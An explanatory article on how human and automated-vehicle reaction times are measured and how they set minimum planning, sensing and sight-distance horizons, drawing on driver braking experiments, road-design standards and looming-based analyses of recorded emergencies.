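# Reaction time as a lower bound on the planning horizon of automated vehicles: how it is measured and used

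## What do reaction time, time-to-react and planning horizon mean?

Reaction time is the time between the start of an event that calls for a response, such as a hazard coming into view, and the start of the response. It matters in road traffic because a vehicle keeps moving while its driver works out what to do. The same is true of an automated vehicle, because the computer that steers, accelerates and brakes also needs time before it can respond. Engineers combine reaction time with braking distance to work out how far ahead the vehicle must see and plan.

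The following example introduces the terms. A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead and stands still in the car's lane.

### From the kerb to the brakes

Before a car slows for a pedestrian, its driver has to notice a shape, recognise it as a person, choose between braking and swerving, and move a foot to the brake. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a US handbook for road-safety practitioners, calls these stages detection, identification, decision and response. In the handbook, reaction time typically runs from when the object enters the driver's field of view to when the driver has just begun to press the pedal or turn the wheel. Most values from driver research lie between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. The stages are not always easy to separate, because there may be no definite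 moment when the pedestrian became visible, and the driver's first identification can be wrong.

Marc Green, in *Driver Reaction Time*, breaks the sequence down further. After recognising a person, the driver still has to combine the person's position with the car's speed to realise that the two will collide. The driver then moves a foot from the accelerator to the brake, and the brakes take about 0.3 seconds to take effect in an emergency. For a surprise of this kind, Green puts the mental stages at about 1.2 seconds and the foot movement at 0.3 seconds, but warns that no standard value can exist.

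A reaction time is therefore hard to interpret unless the source states when the measurement ends. A table in *Osteoarthritis of the knee or hip significantly impairs driving ability (cross-sectional survey)* uses the term only for the mental stages and lists foot movement and brake delay separately. Green notes that most experiments stop timing when the foot touches the pedal. In *Fundamental theorems of traffic flow*, Shui (2022) measures until the vehicle's motion changes, for both drivers and automated systems. Under these three definitions, Green's estimates for a driver reacting to the same pedestrian are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 seconds. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 8 metres in the time between the shortest and the longest. *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023), a standard from the engineering association SAE, is meant to prevent this kind of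 confusion.

An automated vehicle's reaction time is its system latency, the time from when light or radar waves reach a sensor to when the vehicle starts braking or steering. In that time, for example, software must find a pedestrian in the sensor data, work out a response and send a command to the brakes. The software's computing time is only part of this latency, so it understates the vehicle's reaction time. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on a real vehicle in which a driving model called DriveVA met a 1.2-second deadline on its median computing time. It missed the deadline once the measurement also included data handling before and after the computation, and once it was based on the slowest 5% of cases.

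### How far the car travels

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the initial speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration from braking. The first term is the distance covered before braking begins, and the second is the distance covered while braking. The results below are for the example car braking at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road.

| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
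|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | 20.7 m | stops 4.3 m short |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 13.8 m | 34.6 m | 42 km/h |

The car travels as far during the extra second of reaction as it does during the whole of the braking. The last column gives the impact speed, calculated with a formula that *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) reviews for vehicles approaching a pedestrian crossing. The impact speed is the square root of v² − 2a(D − v·t), where D is the distance to the pedestrian. The driver who reacts more slowly has only 4 metres left to brake, so the car loses very little speed before it hits the pedestrian.

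The stopping formula assumes that the brakes reach full force at the end of t. If the 0.3 seconds for the brakes are added to t, the car travels about 4 metres further, and the driver who reacted in half a second stops about 10 centimetres from the pedestrian. In practice, the car already slows somewhat while the brake pressure builds, but Green adds that recent data put the build-up at more than 0.3 seconds and that drivers do not always press the pedal fully.

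The distance covered before braking grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the reaction accounts for a smaller share of the stopping distance at higher speeds. For a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that share is 60% at 50 km/h and 43% at 100 km/h. The same cut in reaction time therefore shortens the stopping distance by a larger percentage in town than on a motorway, although it saves more metres on the motorway.

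The stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill, is v/a, or 2 seconds here. The whole episode lasts 2.5 seconds for the quicker driver and would last 3.5 seconds for the slower one if the road were clear.

### Time needed and time left

Reaction time belongs to the driver or the computer. Two other quantities belong to the situation.

Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or course. The car is 25 metres from the pedestrian and travels at 13.9 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.8 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds starts braking before that time runs out but still hits the pedestrian at 42 km/h, as the table shows. Time to collision does not include the time needed to brake after reacting.

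Time-to-react does make that allowance. It is the time left before the last manoeuvre that avoids a collision must begin. Söntges, Koschi and Althoff, in *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, define it as the longest time a vehicle can stay on its current trajectory and still escape. Braking takes 13.8 of the 25 metres, and the car covers the other 11.2 metres in 0.8 seconds, which is its time-to-react if it can only brake. If there is room to swerve, the time-to-react may be longer, because it depends on the escape manoeuvre that can start latest.

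A collision is avoidable only if the reaction time does not exceed the time-to-react. If the time-to-react is 0.8 seconds, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds meets this condition, but one of 1.5 seconds does not.

"Time-to-reaction" has no settled meaning. People use it both for the time an agent needs to react and for the time a situation leaves it to react. Even the National Academies handbook mixes the two meanings. It introduces perception-response time as "the time drivers have to perceive and respond", which describes the time left, but then gives measurements of the time needed. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a design for catching faults in automated driving, calls the time left "last safe intervention time" and likens it to another author's "time to response".

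*Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018), which concerns a server that detects impending collisions and alerts road users over a mobile network, is clearer. It uses separate symbols for the time an alert takes to arrive, the time a driver then needs to act, and the time that remains to avert the crash. Separating these quantities lets readers see that a correct warning can still come too late.

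### How an automated vehicle looks ahead

An automated vehicle drives by repeating a short cycle. Its sensors record the surroundings. Software then predicts where other road users will go and plans a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point. A controller turns the beginning of that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands while the cycle starts again with new sensor data.

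The planning horizon is how far into the future the planned trajectory extends, in seconds. The replanning interval, the time between one planned trajectory and the next, is usually far shorter. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) describes urban systems that typically replan about ten times a second and plan 10 seconds or more ahead. The car therefore drives only about the first tenth of a second of each trajectory before a new one replaces it.

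The planner in *MPCFormer* (2025) looks 5 seconds ahead and replans every 0.2 seconds. At that horizon, its calculations take about 0.155 seconds, which fits within the interval with little to spare. Processing the scene takes roughly 0.06 seconds whatever the horizon, but the planning itself takes longer as the horizon lengthens, from 0.025 seconds at the shortest setting to 0.095 seconds at 5 seconds. Because computing time is part of the vehicle's reaction time, looking further ahead makes the vehicle slower to react.

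Parts of the cycle can also run at different rates. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tested controllers against a budget of 0.05 seconds per cycle, of which perception took about 0.016. When perception slowed to five updates a second, a controller that held each command until the next update failed badly, but a version that kept correcting its commands between updates drove about as well as before. These fast corrections help a car follow its plan, but they cannot reveal a pedestrian the sensors have not yet detected.

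The prediction horizon, which is separate from the planning horizon, is how many seconds ahead the vehicle forecasts the movement of other road users. In the worked examples of Söntges and colleagues, the forecast and the plan both cover 3 seconds. The forecast marks all the road that other vehicles could occupy if they obey the traffic rules and stay within limits on speed and acceleration. If a car planned 5 seconds ahead with a 3-second forecast, it could not check the last 2 seconds of its plan against moving traffic.

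The sensing horizon is how far ahead the vehicle must be able to detect obstacles, in seconds or in metres. In *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments*, Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2017) convert the time to a distance by multiplying it by the vehicle's top speed. A sensor range of 100 metres amounts to 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h but only 3 seconds at 120 km/h. The sensing horizon must also extend beyond the duration of the plan, because the planner works from the data available when it begins to calculate, but the car starts to follow the result only when the calculation ends. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) points out that the sensors must therefore detect obstacles that matter only after the calculation ends.

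### Automation with and without a human fallback

The industry's scale of automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and cars at Level 4 and above never hand control back to a person. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, but a person must be ready to resume driving when the car signals. A Level 4 or 5 car has no such fallback, so it must handle every failure and hazard itself.

Both kinds are on their way to ordinary buyers and passengers. Volkswagen has begun testing Level 3 driving in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026). TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that the final text of China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems has become public. The standard, which applies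 from July 2027, treats the two levels differently. AutoLab's Chinese commentary, *L3强制国标来了，每次“脱手”将由厂商买单？* (2026), explains that a Level 3 system must check in real time whether the driver is fit to take over. When the system leaves the conditions it was built for, it must either exit safely or request a takeover.

A human fallback adds a second delay, the takeover time, which is how long a person needs to resume driving after the automation asks them to. The car must keep driving safely during that time. The fallback therefore helps with problems the car can foresee, such as the end of the stretch of motorway on which it may drive itself. It can't help with the pedestrian at 25 metres, because that situation leaves 0.8 seconds and even Green's surprised driver, who was already watching the road, needs 1.5. In a sudden emergency, the computer's own latency matters at any level of automation.

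### What new information cannot change

New information cannot change what a vehicle does during its reaction time, so the current plan must already cover that time.

Frequent replanning does not avoid this problem. Suppose the car in the example replans every 0.1 seconds and has a system latency of 0.5 seconds. Five new trajectories take effect in the half-second after the pedestrian steps out, but all five use data from before the step, when the lane was empty. The car travels 7 metres in that time, and its safety over that distance depends on those trajectories.

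Da defines the idea precisely. Suppose two futures are identical until a pedestrian either stays on the kerb or steps out. The car can plan a different trajectory for each future, but the two trajectories must be the same until the sensing delay after that moment has passed, because until then the car has no data that could distinguish the futures. The trajectory it follows during the delay must therefore be safe in both.

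Da uses this to argue against excessive caution. If a car overtaking a slow vehicle in the next lane had to plan around every place that vehicle might be in a few seconds, both lanes would soon count as blocked and the car would have to stay behind. But the slow vehicle cannot fill both lanes at once, and the car will detect which one it takes, so the car can decide the later part of its plan when it has that information.

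It can wait only as long as new information and new plans keep coming. Da concedes that a car that loses its sensors just after planning has only the old trajectory to rely on. Planning can also fail. In *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019), the software has a fixed time to find each new trajectory, and if it finds none, the car begins to brake. The old plan must then leave room for the whole stop, so the shortest safe planning horizon, for which Kousik and colleagues give a proof, includes both the delay before braking and the stopping time. For the car at 50 km/h, with half a second of latency and 2 seconds of braking, that comes to 2.5 seconds.

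## How quickly do drivers brake in experiments?

The last calculation used a computer's delay of half a second. A human driver's delay has to be measured in experiments. Drivers react faster when they know a test is coming, but an experimenter can rarely surprise the same person twice. Researchers have dealt with this problem in different ways, and their choices explain much of the variation in their results.

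### A horn, a buzzer and five drivers

Johansson and Rumar (1965), in *Driver's brake-reaction times*, measured how quickly 321 drivers braked at the sound of a horn. Road engineers usually cite the version published in a journal in 1971. Police stopped the drivers on an open road in Sweden, and the researchers told them that a horn would sound within the next 10 kilometres. They were to press the brake as soon as they heard it and then drive on. The researchers measured the time from the start of the horn to the moment the brake lights came on, according to Herrstedt (2007) in *Reaktionstid*, a Danish literature study.

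These drivers knew that the horn would sound, but not when. To measure the effect of full surprise, Johansson and Rumar tested a separate group of five drivers both with and without a warning. In the surprise condition, a device in the car each driver took to work made a loud sound after anything from a couple of hours to several days of driving, and the sound stopped only when the driver braked. On average, the five drivers' reaction times were 1.35 times as long when they were surprised. Johansson and Rumar then multiplied the times of all 321 warned drivers by this factor. The corrected median was 0.9 seconds, and they estimated that a quarter of drivers would need more than 1.2 seconds.

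The method assumes that surprise slows quick and slow drivers in the same proportion, and that five people are enough to estimate that proportion. Herrstedt reports that a tenth of the warned drivers took 1.5 seconds or more, which the correction raises to about 2.0 seconds. A similar study that Paul Olson led in 1984 found a factor of 1.75, which would raise the median from 0.9 to 1.2 seconds and the cutoff for the slowest tenth from 2.0 to 2.6 seconds.

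Drivers responding to the horn also did not have to find a hazard, recognise it or choose between braking and steering. Johansson and Rumar concluded that reaction times apply only to conditions like those in which they were measured.

### An obstacle over the crest

In 1986, Olson and Sivak tested 64 drivers with a real obstacle, telling them only that the study was about driver behaviour. After 10 to 15 minutes on a quiet rural road, each driver came up a hill at 43 to 50 km/h and saw a block of foam in the lane about 46 metres ahead, leaving 3.3 to 3.8 seconds before a collision at that speed. The median driver pressed the brake 1.1 seconds after first seeing the block, and 95% of drivers had done so within about 1.6 seconds.

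An instrument can record when a driver's foot moves but not when the driver first notices something, so Olson and Sivak had each driver go over the hill again and point out where they had first noticed the block. They measured the distance from that spot to where the driver had released the accelerator on the first run, divided it by the car's speed, and added the time the foot took to reach the brake.

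Green objects in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time* that the clock started on one run and stopped on another, and that by the second run the driver was expecting the block. The calculated reaction time could be too long, because a driver who is looking for the block may spot it from further back than the first time. It could also be too short, because a clock that starts at first sight leaves out any time during which the block was visible but the driver had not yet noticed it. At 13 metres per second, a driver who misplaces the spot by only 4 metres changes the result by 0.3 seconds.

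Green argues more broadly that nearly all the test conditions favoured a quick response. The drivers were fresh and had an experimenter on the back seat, and the block appeared in daylight, just where they were looking, with no other traffic to consider. Olson acknowledged that the drivers may have been more alert than drivers in general. Green concedes that the obstacle itself favoured a slower response, because a small foam block more than three seconds away is not very alarming.

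*Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* brings together four later US studies, most of them on a closed track and one on an open road. The mean response to an unexpected object was about 1.1 seconds, as in Olson and Sivak's study, but the 95th percentile was 2.0 seconds instead of 1.6. A car at 100 km/h travels 11 metres in the extra 0.4 seconds.

These studies also provide another check on the ratio of 1.35 from the five Swedish drivers. *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025), a webinar for US road engineers, lists a track test from the same research in which 38 drivers took 0.99 seconds on average to respond to an unexpected object. The 26 who expected an object took 0.59 seconds. The ratio is about 1.7, much closer to Olson's 1.75 than to 1.35.

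### A barrel from the side

Many real hazards come from the edge of the road, where a driver is slower to notice them. Neil Lerner tested such a hazard in *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers* (1993). His subjects drove their own cars and believed they were rating road quality. On a stretch of highway not yet open to traffic, a large yellow barrel rolled out from behind some bushes, about 61 metres ahead of a car travelling at 64 km/h. Chains stopped it at the shoulder. Timing started when the barrel came into view, whether or not the driver had noticed it.

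The mean reaction time was 1.5 seconds and the 85th percentile was 1.9 seconds. The two slowest drivers took 2.39 and 2.54 seconds, according to the full report on the experiment, the Federal Highway Administration's *Older Driver Perception-Reaction Time for Intersection Sight Distance and Object Detection*. A car braking at 7 m/s² from that speed needs about 23 metres to stop, so the time-to-react was about 2.1 seconds. If the barrel had rolled on into the lane, those two drivers could not have avoided it by braking alone.

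These results describe only 56 people. Lerner's team tested 253, but equipment faults, bad weather and stray traffic left only 116 with valid trials. Of those, 59 braked, 42 only swerved and 15 did neither. The team could time the braking of 56 of the 59, so the percentiles leave out about half the valid sample. Some of the omitted drivers sensibly steered instead, while others may have seen no danger or reacted too late to matter.

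Lerner concluded that 2.5 seconds, the value that US road designers use, is enough for "the full range of drivers". A sample of 56 drivers is too small to show that. Even if one driver in twenty needed more than 2.5 seconds, about a fifth of such samples would include at most one of them, as Lerner's did.

The experiment's main purpose was to compare age groups, and it found no significant difference between them. Drivers aged 20 to 40 averaged 1.44 seconds, those aged 65 to 69 averaged 1.59, and those aged 70 or over averaged 1.49. The youngest group was split, with ten of its 14 drivers braking within 1.43 seconds and the other four taking at least 1.93.

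Age slows drivers' responses more when they have more to work out. Herrstedt describes a Canadian simulator study with signs, pedestrians and other cars at junctions. When a pedestrian appeared during a right turn, 12 drivers aged 65 to 83 took 1.44 seconds to respond, while 12 aged 19 to 22 took 0.97 seconds. The older group was slower in all four situations. Braking for a single clear obstacle may be so well practised that age hardly slows it, but the older volunteers in such studies are also likely to be fitter than older people in general, which would make the effect of age look smaller.

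### Drivers who do not know they are in a study

Everyone in these experiments knew they were being observed. Triggs and Harris therefore timed ordinary Australian traffic without telling the drivers, in *Reaction Time of Drivers to Road Stimuli* (1982). The situations included signals at railway crossings, a car stopped for a tyre change just beyond a crest, and the cables that police laid across the road to catch speeding drivers.

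The results varied much more. *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* (Coley, Wesley and colleagues, 2008) reports 85th-percentile reaction times of 1.5 to 3.6 seconds, depending on the situation. Triggs and Harris concluded that a design value of 2.5 seconds might be too short in some circumstances and strongly recommended a review.

However, drivers can brake late because they are waiting to see whether they need to. Only 44% braked for the tyre change in daylight, which suggests that many saw no need, and some of those who did brake may have waited before deciding. Observing drivers without their knowledge therefore measures how they normally respond rather than how fast they can.

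Researchers can safely stage emergencies in a simulator. Coley and colleagues analysed four trials in the driving simulator at TRL, a British transport research laboratory. The table gives braking times in seconds from a driver's first encounter with each event in three of the trials. In the fourth, on fatigue, drivers had to flash their headlights when a red bar appeared.

| Event | Clock starts when | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
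|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or car emerges | it enters the road | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | it begins to brake | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.01 | 1.30 |
| Motorway gantry collapses | a car hits its support | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Unlit parked car, 203 m ahead | it first becomes visible | 2.17 | 3.35 | 4.79 | 3.52 |

The samples were small, with 36 drivers in the trial that supplied the first two rows, 24 in the gantry trial and 26 in the parked-car trial. Even within one simulator, the mean varied by a factor of four. When the parked car came into view, it was more than 7 seconds away at the 60 mph speed limit, so nobody had to brake at once.

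The choice of starting point also affected the results for pedestrians and emerging cars. In 24% of cases, the driver saw the hazard coming and was already braking when it entered the road. Coley and colleagues had to exclude these cases, so the table omits the drivers who anticipated best.

Coley and colleagues cite an experiment that compared drivers' reactions on a test track and in a simulator when a foam car shot out at a junction. Drivers reached full braking after 2.3 seconds on the track and 2.2 seconds in the simulator, and began to steer after 1.67 and 1.64 seconds. But the time to release the accelerator differed by 0.32 seconds, and the two procedures were not identical. Neither test put the driver in real danger, which Green considers a serious limitation because fear of losing control can affect how people brake.

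### Expectation or urgency?

In a 2000 review of such results, Green argued that expectation has the largest effect on reaction time and can change it by a factor of two. Drivers who know exactly when and where a signal will come need about 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to get a foot to the brake. They need about 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as the pedestrian in the earlier example.

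The Finnish psychologist Heikki Summala replied in the same year that these averages mix urgent situations with ones where drivers could take their time. He pointed out that the median driver responds in less than 1.0 second, well below Green's 1.25, when a traffic light turns yellow and the stop line is close. For an unexpected obstacle about 4 seconds away, he put the average at 1.0 to 1.3 seconds instead of 1.5. He thought drivers learn that a delay often does no harm because the need to brake may disappear.

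The TRL results support Summala, since drivers were by far the slowest to brake in the event that gave them the most time. In a car-following study that Green himself now cites, the mean reaction time likewise fell from 3.01 to 1.35 seconds as the situation became more urgent. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, 2016) also found a strong effect of urgency in recorded crashes and near-crashes.

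Urgency does not explain all the differences in response time. Drivers had almost the same time to collision with Olson and Sivak's foam block as with Lerner's barrel, but they typically responded to the block in 1.1 seconds and to the barrel in 1.5. The block lay straight ahead and responses were timed from when the driver noticed it, while the barrel came from the side and responses were timed from when it appeared. Green adds that extreme urgency can slow a driver's response. For example, a driver who must choose between hitting a lorry and swerving into a ditch may hesitate or do nothing.

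Summala agrees with Green that there is no standard reaction time. For an unexpected hazard a few seconds away in good visibility, the experiments support an average reaction time between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. Green finds almost no data on night driving.

### Why an average is not a safe basis

The distribution of drivers' reaction times is skewed to the right, with most drivers near the fast end and a long tail of slower ones. Nerves and muscles need a minimum time to produce a response, which sets a firm lower limit. There is no such upper limit, and drivers take longer when they look in a mirror, search for the source of a movement or hesitate between two responses.

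In the TRL figures for a braking car ahead, for example, the 15th percentile is 0.19 seconds below the median, but the 85th is 1.02 seconds above it. The slow responses also pull the mean above the median. In another example from Savolainen and colleagues' list, 579 drivers who did not know researchers were observing them responded to an unexpected signal in 1.30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.74. If these times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 4% of the drivers would have braked before the signal appeared.

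Statisticians often use a log-normal distribution instead, in which the logarithm of the reaction time follows a bell curve. It excludes negative times and has a long upper tail. A research brief from UGPTI, a transport institute in North Dakota, recommends it for estimating the range of likely reaction times in crash reconstructions.

The slowest drivers matter because they are the most likely to crash. Suppose an engineer designs a street for 50 km/h using the mean of 1.3 seconds from that group of 579. A driver who reacts in that time and brakes hard needs 32 metres to stop, so the engineer makes sure that drivers can see obstacles from 32 metres away. But the 95th percentile in the group was 2.5 seconds, and a car travels 35 metres in that time, so a driver that slow would hit the obstacle at full speed before touching the brake.

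### From experiments to road design

Road engineers therefore choose a reaction time longer than most drivers need. They use it to calculate the stopping sight distance, the length of road a driver must be able to see to stop for an obstacle. This distance limits, for example, how sharply a road can curve over the top of a hill.

The US value is 2.5 seconds at every speed. It comes from AASHTO, the association of state highway officials that publishes the main US guide to road design. Herrstedt traces it to the guide's 1954 edition. Earlier editions used between 2 and 3 seconds depending on speed, and the reason for choosing 2.5 is unknown. AASHTO later justified the figure with Johansson and Rumar's results, which came at least a decade after the value was set. AASHTO interpreted these results as showing that 2.5 seconds is enough for 90% of drivers.

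*Reaktionstid* (Herrstedt, 2012), a later survey, reports that Germany uses a reaction time of 2.0 seconds at all speeds and Norway uses the same value in all situations. Denmark generally uses 2.0 seconds but allows 4.0 at rural junctions, and Sweden accepts 1.5 or even 1.0 seconds on some urban roads. Herrstedt describes the Nordic values as political choices about what to expect of a normal road user.

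The British Highway Code, which advises drivers rather than setting design standards, implies a much lower figure. It lists a "thinking distance" of one foot for every mile per hour, which Coley and colleagues convert to about 0.68 seconds. They consider this the lower end of what a reasonably alert driver can achieve.

How many drivers each value protects depends on the experiment:

| Value | Distance before braking at 100 km/h | Share of drivers who react in time |
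|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s (United States) | 69 m | over 95% in the four US studies and 55 of Lerner's 56, but under 85% in some of Triggs and Harris's situations |
| 2.0 s (Germany) | 56 m | 95% in the four US studies, over 85% in Lerner's |
| 0.68 s (Highway Code) | 19 m | about 15% when a pedestrian or car emerged at TRL, under 5% in Olson and Sivak's |

Even 2.5 seconds is meant for fairly simple situations. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019) describes the sight distances based on it as usually sufficient for "reasonably competent and alert drivers" to make a hurried stop. It recommends a longer "decision sight distance" at places such as toll plazas and complicated interchanges, where drivers may struggle to understand what they see. This longer distance gives drivers 3.0 seconds before they start braking on a rural road and 9.1 seconds on an urban one.

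These design values don't estimate how quickly a typical driver reacts. The US formula combines a slow reaction with gentle braking, so most drivers need far less road than it provides. At 60 mph, the formula requires 174 metres of visible road. Savolainen and colleagues calculate that drivers would stop in 93 metres on average, and that about 3% would need more than 174 metres.

The distinction matters when someone uses a design value for another purpose. In road design, assuming a longer reaction time is cautious because it gives everyone more room. The same value is lenient as a test of whether a driver reacted properly, because a driver could take twice as long as most people and still pass. Green criticises crash investigators for using 2.5 seconds and other standard values without checking that they suit the case.

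The US value may soon change. In *Acceleration, Deceleration, and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design of Highways*, Savolainen, Gates and colleagues (2024) drafted revisions for AASHTO to consider, and the 2025 webinar presented the recommended reaction time of 2.2 seconds. Megat Johari, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also re-examined the current assumptions in *Revisiting the Design Parameters Related to Stopping Sight Distance*, calling them conservative and tracing them to data from the late 1990s.

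The proposed 2.2 seconds is the 90th percentile among drivers in recorded crashes and near-crashes, so it would keep the level of protection that AASHTO originally claimed for 2.5 seconds. It would shorten the required sight distance at 60 mph from 174 to 160 metres when combined with a slightly higher assumed braking rate. Shorter distances make roads cheaper to build but leave less room for the slowest tenth of drivers.

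## When does the clock start in real traffic?

In an experiment, timing can start when a horn sounds or a barrel rolls into view. In traffic, there is often no such moment. Suppose a car on a side road approaches a junction at a steady 50 km/h and drives straight out in front of a driver who has right of way. The driver can see the car for ten seconds beforehand, and its movement doesn't change when it becomes dangerous. Timing from when the car comes into view gives a reaction time of many seconds, while timing from when it enters the driver's lane gives a very short one, or a negative one if the driver brakes before then.

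Other events have a clear onset but are still poor starting points for measuring reaction time. When the car ahead brakes for a red light that both drivers can see, the driver behind may already be slowing down or may sensibly wait before braking. Engström, Liu and colleagues at Waymo argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022) that a reaction time means little in such cases because nobody has to respond immediately.

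Crash investigators have the same difficulty. They usually assume a reaction time and count it from "time zero", when the driver first detected the hazard. Erazo and Campbell (2022), in *Predicting Driver Emergency Response Onset using Time-to-Impact*, point out that this moment can be hard to identify.

### How fast the vehicle ahead grows

A driver who is closing on another vehicle sees it take up more and more of the view, an effect called looming. A vehicle of width W at distance D takes up an angle of roughly W/D radians. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at W·v/D² radians per second. Dividing this rate by the angle gives v/D, which researchers call inverse tau. If v stays constant, inverse tau equals one divided by the time to collision. The driver can judge it without knowing the distance or the speed, because the image contains both the angle and its growth.

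The figures below are for a driver closing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on a slower car 1.8 metres wide.

| Distance | Angle | Growth of the angle | Inverse tau | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.018 rad | 0.0018 rad/s | 0.1 per second | 10 s |
| 50 m | 0.036 rad | 0.0072 rad/s | 0.2 per second | 5 s |
| 25 m | 0.072 rad | 0.029 rad/s | 0.4 per second | 2.5 s |

Each time the distance halves, the car's apparent size doubles and its rate of growth quadruples. In laboratory tests, people who expect an object to grow can detect a rate of about 0.003 radians per second. At 100 metres the car grows more slowly than that, so even an attentive driver cannot see that the gap is closing until about 77 metres remain.

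Suppose the driver brakes at 45 metres. The reaction time is 5.5 seconds if the clock starts at 100 metres, 3.2 seconds if it starts when the driver could first detect that the gap is closing, and 0.5 seconds if it starts when inverse tau reaches 0.2. If the same driver instead looks up from a phone with 25 metres left, the car's image is growing almost ten times as fast as the detection limit, and braking can follow within a second. The driver's abilities are the same in both cases, but evidence that the gap is closing builds much more slowly in the first.

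### Braking in recorded emergencies

Markkula and colleagues tested whether looming explains when drivers brake in real emergencies. They analysed 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which one vehicle closed on another from behind. A near-crash is an event in which only a sudden manoeuvre, typically braking at more than half the acceleration of gravity, prevented a collision. Most events came from SHRP 2, a US study that recorded 3,147 drivers in instrumented cars over more than 80 million kilometres. The other 100 came from commercial fleets in the United States and Africa, which included trucks and buses.

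Annotators marked where each driver was looking and how wide the vehicle ahead appeared in the video, which gave the looming. The researchers then fitted a three-part line to the acceleration of the driver's vehicle: level before braking, sloping as the driver braked harder, and level again at maximum braking. They took the start of the slope as the start of braking. A grid search chose the two levels, the slope and its starting time that gave the smallest squared error. In 282 of the 301 events with enough data, the line explained at least 70% of the variation in acceleration.

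Drivers' behaviour changed at an inverse tau of about 0.2 per second, when 5 seconds remained before a collision at constant speed. The 142 drivers who had looked away and looked back only after this threshold began braking an average of 0.42 seconds after looking back, and all but one did so within a second. Of the 122 drivers who were watching the road when the situation crossed the threshold, 80 braked within a second after it, 20 braked before it and 22 took longer. The videos of very late braking often show something that misled the driver, such as a slow vehicle that signalled to leave the motorway but then stopped in its lane. The pattern was similar for cars, trucks and buses.

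Brake lights explained much less. They were on throughout 59% of the events and off throughout another 7%. In the remaining third, drivers usually braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six seconds after. Markkula and colleagues conclude that long reaction times in emergencies mostly reflect how slowly a situation becomes urgent after the moment a researcher chose as its start. They consider brake reaction time meaningful mainly for drivers who look back at the road and see an obvious threat, since the reaction can then be timed from the end of the glance.

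The end of the interval can be unclear too. Drivers pressed the brake gradually when the situation was less urgent, and a driver may take two seconds or more to reach full braking. A researcher who stops the clock at the first slight deceleration will record a much shorter time than one who waits for hard braking.

### Did the recordings leave out the quick drivers?

Drivers who brake early rarely end up in a near-crash, so the recordings could make braking look later than it normally is. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026), an analysis of 2,932 vehicles in ordinary US traffic, found that inverse tau averaged 0.093 per second in routine following and 0.168 per second when drivers started to slow down. Drivers in the recorded emergencies typically started braking at values above 0.168, which is some evidence of this bias.

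Markkula and colleagues give two reasons why selection cannot explain the whole pattern. First, selection could account for the lack of early braking, but it would not make so many drivers brake just after the threshold. Second, they used the recorded emergencies to predict the average reaction times in four simulator studies, which had not selected drivers by outcome. The prediction explained 73% of the differences between the four averages, which ranged from about 1 to 3 seconds. Four averages are a small test. However, Safe-D (2021), a US research project on how people take over from automation, also found that models based on looming fit drivers' responses better than models with a standard reaction time.

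The timing results also exclude 11 drivers who were still looking away at the moment of collision or closest approach, and ten who looked at the road but never reacted, all of whom crashed. "Within a second" therefore applies only to drivers who looked and responded. It can't be used to set how long a plan should allow for drivers who don't look or don't respond.

The threshold is also inexact, because the recordings fit a limit of 0.02 radians per second on the growth of the angle about as well as a limit of 0.2 on inverse tau. For a car 1.8 metres wide, both limits are reached at the same moment only if the distance is then 18 metres. In the example above, inverse tau reaches 0.2 at 50 metres, but the growth of the angle reaches 0.02 radians per second only at 30 metres, two seconds later. The choice of limit matters most for slow vehicles seen from far away.

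### Starting the clock at the first surprise

Looming does not always call for a reaction. A driver behind a car that is turning off the road may deliberately close the gap, expecting the car to be gone in time. The vehicle ahead looms, but the driver has no reason to brake unless it stops halfway through the turn. Engström and colleagues therefore start the clock at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. Their method has five steps:

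1. Annotators state what a driver would expect in the situation, for example that the car ahead will keep its speed.
2. They state the surprising alternative, such as that the car brakes and the driver must act at once.
3. They mark the first visible evidence for the alternative. For a car ahead, this is the first surprising brake light or the first surprising deceleration, whichever comes earlier.
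4. They mark when the evidence has become conclusive. For a car ahead, this is when its angle grows by 0.05 radians per second.
5. They calculate the time between the two marks, called the ramp-up time, and use it to predict the reaction time, which runs from the first mark to the start of the evasive manoeuvre.

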